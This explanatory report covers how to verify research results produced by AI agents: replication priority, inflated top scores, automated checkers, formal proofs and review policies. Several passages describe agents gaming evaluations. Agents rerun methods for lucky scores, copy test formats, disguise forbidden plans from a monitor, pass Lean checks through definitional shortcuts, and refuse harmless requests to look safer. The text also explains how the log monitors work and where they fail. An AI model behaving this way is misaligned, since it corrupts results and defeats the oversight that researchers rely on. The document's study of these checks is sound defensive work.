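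A team can estimate that waste by counting the experiments that build on a result. In Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study, agents posted their code to a shared forum, where other agents could extend it. Software that records which code each experiment started from can count these experiments automatically. But only future use matters because, as Isager and colleagues point out, a replication can only improve decisions that people have not yet made. If 200 finished experiments relied on a result, but nobody will use it or them again, finding an error in it now would not prevent any further waste.

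Replicating important results early reduces the number of experiments wasted if they are wrong. Suppose five agents start building on a result that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and together they run ten half-hour experiments an hour. A replication takes one processor four hours. If it starts immediately, the agents run 40 experiments before it finishes, and on average eight are wasted. If it starts a day later, they run 280, and on average 56 are wasted. The delay wastes an average of 24 more processor-hours, six times as many as the replication uses.

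Most early results never become the basis for anything. If only one in ten does, replicating all ten early takes 40 processor-hours to save 24. It makes more sense to replicate a result once other agents start using it.

### Why the top score is too high

Agents are most likely to build on the result at the top of the leaderboard, and its score is usually too high. A method can rank first because it is good or because it was lucky, and luck inflates the top score more when more methods are compared.

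Suppose every method is equally good and the scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of two points. A single method has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than four points too high. The chance that the best of *n* methods does so is 1 − 0.977<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Methods tried | Average luck in the top score | Chance that the top score is over four points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2% |
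| 10 | 3.1 points | 21% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 90% |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | Almost 100% |

In practice some methods are better than others, so luck explains only part of the winner's lead over the average method. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, luck explains about half of it.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could measure its error on six models, while the researchers kept a seventh hidden. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, and anyone who saw only that result would have thought the problem was solved. But the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

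Selection also affects published research. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the median effect size was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The paper attributes some of this drop to the researchers replicating only positive results, which are more likely to have benefited from chance.

There is evidence that the problem is often smaller than this in machine learning. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents search for better models on eight data sets and scored every attempt on the same validation data. Another agent then summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (32 is roughly 24 words), and a fresh agent built a model from that summary without seeing the validation data or the original code. The new models mostly performed as well as the originals. A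 summary that short has little room for quirks of the validation data, so the improvements were probably real.

Test size explains much of the difference. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples. Chance moves a score by less than half a point on 5,000 examples at 90% accuracy, but by about eight points on 30 problems at 30% accuracy. In the *cua-speedrun* search, the agent tuned its methods on only six models.

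The same procedure can expose overfitting. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. The inflated scores disappeared when fresh agents worked from the short summaries. The test caught all the overfitted results and wrongly flagged 9% of the legitimate ones. These agents were overfitting blatantly, so a score inflated by a few points of ordinary luck would be harder to detect.

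The usual remedy is to retest the winner with new seeds on data that played no part in choosing it. The new score is as likely to be too low as too high. But if the team retests its ten best methods and picks a new winner from those scores, the winning score is again likely to be too high, and that method needs another test. Chen and colleagues note that the best of their roughly 150 scores is biased upwards, and they kept their simulated conversations for this final test.

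### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A quick check can help decide which results need a full replication. Suppose a team has 100 results, 20 of them wrong, and each replication takes ten hours, so replicating them all would take 1,000 hours. Luo and colleagues measured 78% sensitivity and a 30% false alarm rate for audits by a language model. At those rates, an audit would flag about 40 of the 100 results. Replicating only those would take about 400 hours but leave about four of the 20 wrong results unreplicated.

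Whether that is a good trade depends on what the team would do if the audit found no problems. The table shows the same audit applied to A, B and C.

| Result | Chance it is wrong | If the audit flags it | If the audit finds nothing | Loss a replication still prevents after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 12% | 1.6% | 13 hours, for a cost of 10 |
| B | 30% | 53% | 12% | 4.7 hours, for a cost of 1 |
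| C | 50% | 72% | 24% | 1 hour, for a cost of 2 |

A and B are worth replicating whatever the audit finds, so a team that has the capacity to replicate both may as well start immediately. The audit changes the decision only for C. Low-effort screening works best on results of middling importance, and a clean audit is a poor reason to skip a replication when an error would have very serious consequences.

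Isager and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for published studies, in which a formula produces a shortlist and people then read the candidates closely. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which used AI reviewers' scores to sort papers written by an autonomous system, suggests giving borderline papers more human attention. This makes sense if a closer look could move them above or below the cutoff. But a paper can get an excellent score for its writing and still contain a bug, so the papers with borderline quality scores aren't necessarily the ones whose correctness is most in doubt.

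### Why some replications should stay random

If a team replicates only the results at the top of its ranking, it learns nothing about the rest. For example, a team might give results from routine coding tasks a low priority because it believes agents rarely make mistakes on them. If that belief is wrong, the team won't find the errors, and further replications won't correct the ranking.

Isager and colleagues acknowledge that choosing studies by replication value also makes it impossible to estimate how many studies in a field would replicate. A team can avoid both problems by reserving part of its budget for randomly chosen results.

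Suppose the team replicates the 20 highest-priority results out of 1,600, plus 40 drawn at random from the rest. To estimate how many of the 1,600 are wrong, the team counts each wrong result it finds as 1/π wrong results, where π is the chance that result had of being selected. A wrong result among the top 20 counts once, because it was certain to be selected, while one from the random draw counts as about 40, because its chance was about one in 40.

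| Group | Results | Replicated | Chance of selection | Found wrong | Each one counts as | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest priority | 20 | 20 | 100% | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All others | 1,580 | 40 | 2.5% | 2 | 39.5 | 79 |
| Total | 1,600 | 60 | | 8 | | 85 |

Eight of the 60 replications (13%) found an error, but the estimated error rate for the whole batch is 5.3%, or 85 of 1,600 results. The 13% figure is too high for the batch because the team deliberately chose results it thought were more likely to contain errors. The 5.3% estimate assumes that the replications catch every error, so the true rate could be higher.

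The estimate is also imprecise, because almost all of it comes from two wrong results. Calculated the same way as for spot checks, the error rate among the low-priority results could be as high as 15%, or about 235 wrong results. The team could narrow this range by moving some of its budget from the top of the list to the random draw, but it would catch fewer of the most damaging errors.

The team can also use random replications to correct the ranking. In the example, 30% of the high-priority results were wrong, compared with 5% of the others, so the ranking does identify results that are more likely to be wrong. If the team had assumed an error rate of 1% for the low-priority group, it should now use about 5%, which makes each of those results five times as valuable to replicate and will move some of them up the list. If both wrong results in that group came from the same kind of task,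 the team can replicate a few more randomly chosen results from that kind of task to see whether it has underestimated the risk there.

For the weights to work, the team has to record each result's chance of selection when it makes the draw, then replicate every result drawn. If reviewers skip the ones that look like they would take too many resources to replicate, those results have no chance of selection. No weight can make up for that, so the estimate describes only the results that take fewer resources.

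## Using machine checks to reduce what people must read

A team can also have a computer check every result first and send people only the ones it flags. Suppose an automated checker catches 80% of wrong results and mistakenly flags 5% of sound ones. If 80 of 1,600 results are wrong, it flags 64 of those and 76 of the 1,520 sound ones. People then have 140 results to check instead of 1,600. At three a day, one reviewer needs 47 working days instead of 533. The other 1,460 results pass without human review, including 16 that are wrong.

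In general, if *N* results have an error rate of *p*, and the checker has sensitivity *s* and false alarm rate *f*, then

flagged results = *N* · (*p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

wrong results that pass = *N* · *p* · (1 − *s*)

| Change to the example | Results flagged for people | Wrong results among them | Wrong results that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 64 | 16 |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 152 | 76 | 4 |
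| Sensitivity of 40% | 108 | 32 | 48 |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 79 | 64 | 16 |
| False alarm rate of 30% | 520 | 64 | 16 |
| Error rate of 20% | 320 | 256 | 64 |

When most results are sound, the false alarm rate has the biggest effect on how much people must read. In the example, each extra percentage point adds about 15 results for people to read. Sensitivity hardly changes the amount of reading, but it determines how many errors get through.

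A checker can therefore seem better when it has become worse. If it flagged only 40% of wrong results instead of 80%, reviewers would have fewer results to read and would find half as many errors. The agents would seem to have improved, even though the share of wrong results that passed had tripled from 20% to 60%.

To notice this, people have to audit a random sample of the results that passed, sized like any other spot check. Auditing 60 of them brings the total to 200 checks, an eighth of the batch. If the checker had stopped catching errors, those 60 would very probably include at least one, but a sample that small can't reliably distinguish 16 missed errors in the batch from 48.

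### How Anthropic's study checked 1,601 methods

In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues relied heavily on machine checks because their agents proposed 1,601 methods for training bad behaviour out of AI models, far more than people could have rerun.

Before the agents used a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its test examples and 25 model responses to decide whether to accept it. Each of the ten behaviours had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve on and one hidden benchmark, so the researchers read very roughly 2,000 to 3,000 short texts. They would have read the same number if the agents had proposed 16,000 methods.

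Before training a model, an agent had to write a short report describing its method, the reasons for it, the training data and the settings. The software then froze the report and later posted it next to the score. In the mathematics example, an agent that predicted better reasoning in general couldn't rewrite its report to say that it had expected an improvement only in geometry. Even with frozen reports, an agent can still submit 150 of them and get one good score by chance.

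Two AI monitors then had to approve the method before training could start. One read the code to ensure that the agent didn't use training data from itself or another leading model, use any test data, or have a larger model generate data. The other compared the report with the code. It rejected the method if the code did something materially different or the report left out a detail needed to repeat the experiment. Approval covered only that exact code, and the scoring program could not score a model without it.

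The agents never saw the test questions. They submitted a trained model and got back only overall scores. The hidden benchmark's data was stored under a separate user account, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading it. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) similarly proposes that economists log an agent's whole search, then evaluate the winner on data set aside until the search is over.

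One of Chen and colleagues' side experiments shows why a single accurate score isn't enough. They had agents work on preventing prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads, and scored them on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, making the model worse on one of them, so it would have been wrong to report that the method prevents prompt injection.

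Another automatic check tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following to catch methods that damaged the model's general abilities. It rejected a method only if the score was clearly below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of about 11 points could pass. The instruction-following score fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed. If the training had no real effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The check judged each method separately, so it missed a pattern that a person can see by looking at the ten results together.

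The checks also depended on someone anticipating the shortcuts. In a separate run, 12 agents spent a week making a 32-billion-parameter model safer in ten ways at once. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so Chen and colleagues had added a check for this. Failing that check contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring submission failed it and scored more than twice as high as the best one that passed, so without the check, a model that refused harmless requests would probably have won.

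In the main study, the top method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The comparison wasn't fair, because the safety researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

A further experiment tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the model and tested over 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

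### What 39 flags mean

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' logs, including their written reasoning, for cheating. The logs were too long to read in one go, so the monitor split them into parts and gave each part a suspicion score from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 on any part flagged the whole log. This rule helps catch brief attempts, but it also increases false alarms. If a log has 50 parts and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of honest logs get flagged. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore read every flagged log in full to check whether the agent had cheated.

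It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4% of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent made training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none was the winner that Chen and colleagues reported.

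The two monitors that approved methods before training had little chance of stopping the reruns, because the code matched the report and broke none of the three rules. The problem showed up only in the agent's reasons for submitting the same thing twice.

The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of methods, but the true share could be well above that. If they caught only half of the cases, there were 78. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that they caught most, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. A monitor has less evidence to check when a model solves hard problems without writing down its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or hide its selection of lucky runs.

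Cheating is also different from error, so even a perfect count of cheating attempts wouldn't give the error rate. If an agent accidentally trains one model for twice as long as another, its result is wrong, but this monitor isn't designed to flag accidents. The monitor may also flag an agent that tries to copy a test and gains nothing, even though its reported score is sound.

When a checker does look for wrong results, a team can convert the share it flags into an error rate, but only if it knows both of the checker's own error rates:

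*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the opening example, the checker flags 8.75% of the results, and the formula gives an error rate of (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 5%. A team that used 8.75% as the error rate would overestimate the errors by three quarters. If none of the 1,600 results were wrong, the same checker would still flag 80 of them.

Having people check the flags helps, but it doesn't reveal what the checker missed. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* describes a project in which experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 AI-reported problems they reviewed. According to the presentation, this figure isn't the share of the 2,500 papers that contain errors. The confirmation rate could be 83% whether the AI auditors had found nearly all the errors or only a tenth of them.

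The number of flags also depends on which model is the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 papers written by research agents that had already been graded for integrity by an AI judge. They gave the same instructions to a model from another company, and it passed twice as many papers as the first judge.

Adding judges helps less when they are similar models. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine whose errors overlapped so much that it was equivalent to about two independent votes.

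### What automated checkers find

Luo and colleagues found that giving an AI checker the logs and code as well as the paper improves its performance by an amount that depends on the flaw.

| Flaw | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
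| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by their test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

When given only the paper, the checker was more likely to report leaked data in a sound project than in a flawed one. When it also had the logs and code, it did best on leaks, which usually leave a trace in the code. It missed a third of the cases where the agent had chosen results by their test score. To find such cases, it had to compare the paper with every experiment the agent had run.

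At the average rates over all four flaws, a checker given only the paper would flag about 710 of the 1,600 results and miss 42 of the 80 wrong ones. With logs and code, it would flag about 520 and miss 17, and only 12% of the flagged results would be wrong. In Luo and colleagues' test, 72% of the flagged projects were flawed, because they had put flaws in half of their projects, while only 5% of the 1,600 results are wrong. A checker's published precision (the share of its flags that are right) can therefore be much higher than the precision a team would get on results with fewer errors.

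This checker used a lightweight model from 2025, and some newer checkers do much better on narrower jobs. *ReproBridge* (2026) is about packaging research code so that agents can reproduce the results. Two people checked 818 outcomes of reproduction tasks from eight papers and judged 39 invalid. Half the outcomes came from runs with the original code and half from runs with a refined version. The original code produced 33 of the invalid outcomes and the refined code only six, so refining the code helped directly. On the refined half, an audit by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, flagged five of the six invalid outcomes and only one of the 403 valid ones, so it would save people almost all of the reading. Its sensitivity of 83% is based on only six invalid outcomes, though, and the true figure could plausibly be below 40%.

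How well automated checks work depends as much on the kind of error as on the model. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which automated verifiers with access to the logs found nearly all the execution failures that researchers had planted, but fewer of the mismatches between paper and code. A crashed run usually leaves an error message, but to find a mismatch, the verifier has to work out what the paper claims and what the code does, then decide whether the difference matters.

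Errors of omission are even harder for machines to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers, and every AI system it tested struggled to notice when something was missing. In a similar study by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors. Nobody knows how well either result carries over to real papers, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Omissions are a particular worry with research agents, because a report that leaves out 99 failed attempts has nothing in its text for a checker to flag.

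#### Tracing the numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a simple program can't reliably check the numbers in a report by searching for them in the agent's files. They labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by agents, and about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. In the mathematics example, the agent might report the shuffled model's score as the ordered model's. A search would accept that claim, as it did for 87 to 95% of the misplaced numbers in the study.

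Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It certifies a claim only if the match is clearly better than the match for similar numbers nearby. People agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%). An AI model given the same evidence accepted more of the sound claims, but also about three times as many misplaced numbers.

The program achieves this accuracy by leaving most claims undecided. It certified only 23% of them, and people found that well over half of the rest were sound too. A team that treated every uncertified number as false would reject more sound claims than unsound ones. If people check the uncertified claims themselves, the program saves them about a quarter of the work of tracing numbers, but it doesn't assess the quality of the experiment.

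Automated checks also need the relevant files. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 code repositories that research agents had produced and found that 92 lacked the evidence for a reliable check. In 79 of those, the data or the trained model was unavailable. If the same share of the 1,600 results could not be checked automatically, people would have to review nearly 800 of them, however good the checker was.

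#### Helping people check faster

Machine checks can also reduce the time a person spends checking each result. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that runs a paper's code, compares its claims with earlier work and gives the reviewer a report of the evidence. In a test with reviewers, the reports cut the average review time by 74% and raised the number of issues found per paper from 5.6 to 9.4. If the same reduction applied to agents' results, a two-hour check would take about half an hour, and the 140 flagged results would take 12 working days instead of 47. Reviewers who rely on the reports may miss whatever the reports miss, so a team should plant some errors that the reports don't mention and see whether reviewers still find them.

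Some of the benefit of machine checks comes from checking things that people would otherwise skip. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One AI reviewer reported a problem in the raw code that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. The scientist assessing that review commented that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the code.

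### When agents ignore their reviewers

A machine check can be correct without reducing the work people have to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions written by people. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for processor time. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

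The agents were told to get AI reviews of their drafts from other agents and outside services. No draft was accepted in dozens of rounds of the agents' own reviews, and the AI reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. Both agents had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, even though each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

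If the researchers had read only papers that the AI reviewers had accepted, they wouldn't have had to read either one. But neither paper was good, so the experiment can't show how many good papers this rule would block, and an AI reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same result. The sample was also very small, and the human reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers. A repeat on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

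Software can force agents to act on a review. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to reanalyse about 315 finance papers under many different assumptions. In the first round, an auditing agent found that 49 of the new analyses had errors that made their estimates unreliable. No analysis could pass the final check until the agents had fixed every such error the auditor found. After 535 rounds of audits, 108 less severe but still serious findings remained in 69 papers. Only 14 of these findings, in 13 papers, could change an estimate.

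For someone with a few days for checking, a list of 13 papers is much more useful than a list of 315. The auditor may have missed errors in the others, so the random audit of passed results is still necessary. Forced revision also gives agents a reason to satisfy the auditor without fixing the problem, for example by removing the passage it flagged, so it is worth including some heavily revised results in the audit.

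### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof is the best case for machine checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or agents write a proof as code, and a small program checks every step. The program catches essentially every broken step, so nobody has to reread the argument or trust the AI model that wrote it, however the model produced it. Ding and colleagues call this the purest case of an automatic verifier.

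Writing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and checking it took 17 hours, about a fifth as long as the search. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announcement, but the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. In this case, that means checking that the statement includes a smooth outside force driving the fluid, because the proof covers that version of the problem and not the one without a force.

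That comparison is necessary because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira give several examples. In one project, agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. In a formalisation of kinetic theory, a human reviewer noticed that a theorem was true only because a class of objects it referred to contained nothing but the zero function. When models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, an automatic filter rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors.

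Another shortcut, using Lean's placeholder to assume a result without proof, is easier to catch. One audit of 44 proofs rejected 19 because they relied on it. Lean can list every assumption a proof uses, so a script can find these placeholders automatically, but the list doesn't reveal misleading definitions. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that agents could also compare formal statements with the intended claims, while people recheck a random sample of the comparisons to estimate how often each agent is wrong.

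### Why most experiments have no equivalent

A proof contains everything needed to establish its conclusion, but the record of an experiment doesn't. The claim that ordered problems improve mathematical reasoning extends to models, problems and seeds that nobody has tried. Even if a computer verified every line of code and every log entry, the claim could be false, because the scores might be due to chance or the effect might exist only in the model tested.

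Some claims in machine learning are closer to proofs because a computer can check them directly. If an agent says its program runs faster and gives the same output on a fixed set of inputs, a computer can test both claims by running the program. Ding and colleagues note that several of the clearest successes of AI in research work this way, including FunSearch, which tests each program that a language model proposes and has found new mathematical results. Agents can produce thousands of candidates for such tasks without anyone reading the failures. Checking becomes difficult again when people want to conclude more than the test measured, as with the prompt injection method that worked on only one benchmark.

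Outside such tasks, good automatic verifiers are rare. Ding and colleagues found nine research systems that work in a closed loop, using one experiment's result to choose the next. Only one used an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language model agents. Seven ran experiments again without any outside confirmation.

Even so, a computer can check parts of an ordinary experiment almost as conclusively as Lean checks a proof step. A short script can compare the number of training steps in the two runs, and would have caught the misplaced line in the mathematics example every time. Another can confirm that no test problem appears word for word in the training data, although it will miss reworded copies. A team can write these scripts once and then run them on every result with almost no extra effort. But no script can determine whether two extra correct answers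 from one small model support a claim about mathematical reasoning.

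## Rules for using results that no person has checked

When 20 results arrive each day and one reviewer checks three, most results wait months for a person to read them or are never read. A laboratory in this position can produce fewer results, add reviewers, check each result less carefully, or use some results that nobody has read.

### What each choice costs

The agents can produce fewer results without sitting idle. Instead of running 20 experiments a day with one seed each, they could run four with five seeds each, using about the same amount of computing. The reviewer would nearly keep up, and fewer of the results would be due to luck. But the laboratory would try only four ideas a day, and Gusev and Bernal Neira expect that if a field holds back, others will do the work.

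The laboratory would need seven reviewers instead of one to check all 20 results at two hours each. At $150 an hour, the extra six cost $5,400 a day, and if the agents double their output, the team has to double. Good reviewers are also hard to find, because agents now do much of the routine work that junior researchers used to learn from. Gusev and Bernal Neira want fields to train more people anyway, though they doubt that many would choose a career checking what machines produce. Software developers want to spend only about 7% of their time on review, according to DX's *what are code reviews even for*. Laboratory sciences also need more bench space, and Google DeepMind suggests that public research bodies rent theirs out to scientists with predictions to test.

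Auditing a few results well probably catches more errors than checking every result lightly. In six hours a day, a reviewer can do three two-hour audits or read 20 reports for 18 minutes each. If an audit catches 80% of the errors in a result, each quick reading would have to catch more than 12% for the readings to find more errors overall, and an 18-minute reading probably catches less than that. All 20 results would also be signed off, so people may use them as if someone had audited the code.

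Using an unchecked result sometimes risks very little. If an agent uses a result only to choose its next half-hour experiment, and the result has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average loss is a minute and a half of processor time, which doesn't justify a two-hour check. But the loss could be enormous if the result helps decide whether to release a model.

Many software teams already use unchecked work without having decided to. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the monitoring company Faros AI in which the number of code changes nobody reviewed rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI.

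### Three levels of trust

Gusev and Bernal Neira want each field to decide openly how much checking each kind of result needs. They distinguish three levels of trust:

- **Mechanical checks:** a program verifies a proof, reruns code or runs a test. It can't tell whether the experiment tested the right thing.
- **Judgement by agents:** an agent reviews the argument, compares it with earlier work and assesses whether it matters. It may share the blind spots of the agent that produced the result.
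- **Judgement by people:** people do the same job, but they run out of time and sometimes can't do it at all. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, without being able to certify it. A computer later verified it.

Gusev and Bernal Neira leave the choice of level to each field. A machine learning laboratory might adopt rules like these:

| Kind of result | Check required before use | Reason |
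|---|---|---|
| A program runs faster and gives the same output on fixed tests | Mechanical | A computer can test the whole claim |
| One training method beat another, and an agent will use this to pick its next experiment | Agents | An error wastes little |
| A training method is good enough for the next product | Agents, with people auditing a random sample | An error costs more, but the company can reverse it |
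| A model is safe enough to release | People | Nobody may be able to undo the harm |

Under the proposal, agents take over judging a kind of result only when an audit shows that they judge it no worse than people do, however long the backlog is. The audit must use the field's own results and the current model, and if agents do badly in an audit, people take the judging back. Some judgements, such as how important a result is, have no known right answer, so auditors compare them with what happened later. The field publishes the evidence for each change, with the model and the date.

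"No worse than people" is a fairly low standard, because human reviewers miss most planted errors. But agents can be riskier than people with the same average accuracy, because copies of one model tend to miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend using a reviewing model from another developer, which reduces the overlap in missed errors but doesn't eliminate it.

The audits also go out of date when the model changes. Suppose agents and people both catch about 80% of planted errors. To show with reasonable confidence that the agents are no more than ten percentage points worse, a team needs roughly 200 planted errors for each group. At two hours per check, people would need 400 hours to do their share, or 67 working days for a team with six reviewer-hours a day. Agents can easily repeat their share with each new model, but people may have to repeat theirs too if the new model's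 errors are subtler, and they couldn't do that every month. The laboratory could keep using the audited model for work that nobody will read, and measure the new one before switching.

A field may also keep people involved where agents judge just as well, for instance because a correct result could do harm. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a drug-discovery model that somebody redirected to seek toxicity. In under six hours, it proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. An error rate doesn't measure whether such results should exist, so Gusev and Bernal Neira want a separate check for that. They also ask fields to state any rule that keeps people involved for such reasons as a policy, and to give the reason, so that nobody mistakes it for a claim about what agents can't do.

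### A status on every claim

Researchers have no accepted way to publish a result that agents have reviewed but no person has read. Presenting it as checked by a person would be false, and holding it back might mean it never appears. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose releasing such work with each claim labeled as machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling, or reviewed by a person. A single label for the whole paper wouldn't be much use, because one paper can contain both a verified theorem and an experiment that nobody has rerun.

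The record for each claim would also list its assumptions, links to the proof or code, the search for earlier work, and what the result is for. In the mathematics example, readers could see that the result supports only a weak conclusion, because the record might state that the ordered model solved two more of 30 problems with one seed, that a script confirmed equal training steps, that an agent audited the code, and that no person has read the report.

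"Audited by sampling" is the easiest status to misread, because it describes a batch rather than each result in it. If a person checks 60 results from a batch of 1,600 and finds no errors, the other 1,540 are still unchecked.

The label "reviewed by a person" has a different problem, because people can sign without reading. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that if careers depend on how much people review, the easy course is to approve more than anyone could read. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* examined 77,949 code changes and found that 62% of approvals had no comment, and that 509 came faster than anyone could have read the change. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, and Reviewsaur sells a product meant to solve this problem. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, describes developers who approve whatever the AI reviewer doesn't comment on. Changes approved this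 way would be labeled as reviewed by a person even though only an AI had checked them.

A more specific record would help. "Reran the code with five new seeds" is easier to verify than "reviewed", because a rerun leaves logs. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, also wants papers to state who is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. Readers would then know whom to ask, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a responsible person who can't check a claim can only sign for it.

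Marking results as unread may also put a laboratory at a disadvantage to one that leaves the label off. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. The scheme therefore probably won't spread unless journals and funders require it.

### Human review only for risky changes

Some software teams already have people review only the changes they judge risky, and rely on tests and agents for the rest. Orosz reports that Uber gives code changes risk profiles. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes an unnamed company's switch to this approach (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code). Every change there used to need an engineer's approval, which became a bottleneck when output nearly doubled. The company's security standard still requires controls that prevent one person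 from releasing a risky change alone.

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a better-documented case. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The team tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts, which are changes that somebody later has to undo (Wang and colleagues, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026).

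That target suits software because bad code often breaks something people notice, while a wrong experimental result usually breaks nothing. If the ordered model won only because a misplaced line gave it extra training, the false gain could stay in the records for years without causing an incident. A research team that copied this rule would see few reverts however little it checked, so it would need random audits and planted errors instead.

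The team also needs a measure of risk that the agents can't easily influence. An agent that rates its own results can avoid review by calling them routine. A safer approach is to base the risk level on what people will do with the result, and to have reviewers check a random share of the low-risk results.

If reviewers stop reading routine results, they may also gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the risky ones. Developers use reviews to explore alternatives and learn what their colleagues are building, as well as to find defects. DX cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments were about defects.

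Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Those who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up, but the busiest teams may be the most likely to try it, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless. The strategies that developers found most useful were giving review more support and resources, moving work back to authors, and directing reviewers' attention to what matters most. One way to move work back is to require a change to pass an automated check before its author may ask a person to review it. Cate (2026) set out to build such a check in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*.

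### Limits on unchecked work

A laboratory can also limit how many results may wait for review, and stop the agents when the queue reaches that limit. Factories and software teams have long used such limits, often under the name kanban. In a steady queue, the average wait in days is the number of results waiting divided by the number checked each day. With a limit of 15 and three checks a day, a new result waits about five working days.

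The agents would reach that limit on the first day and then produce only three results a day, so this rule also reduces output. Its advantage is that the reviewer sees recent work before many other experiments depend on it. While the agents wait, they can rerun each other's experiments. Mo proposes a similar rule that stops work for human review after a set number of experiments or hours of computing. Work would also stop when an agent moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis, when its confidence drops, or when its outputs look unusual.

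A stricter rule forbids agents from building on a result until it passes a given check. In Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study, the software didn't score a method until two AI monitors had approved it, which is close to this rule. Gusev and Bernal Neira required a fresh agent to review every result. Neither project made agents wait for a person. With a backlog of 340, an agent that had to do so would wait months before its next step.

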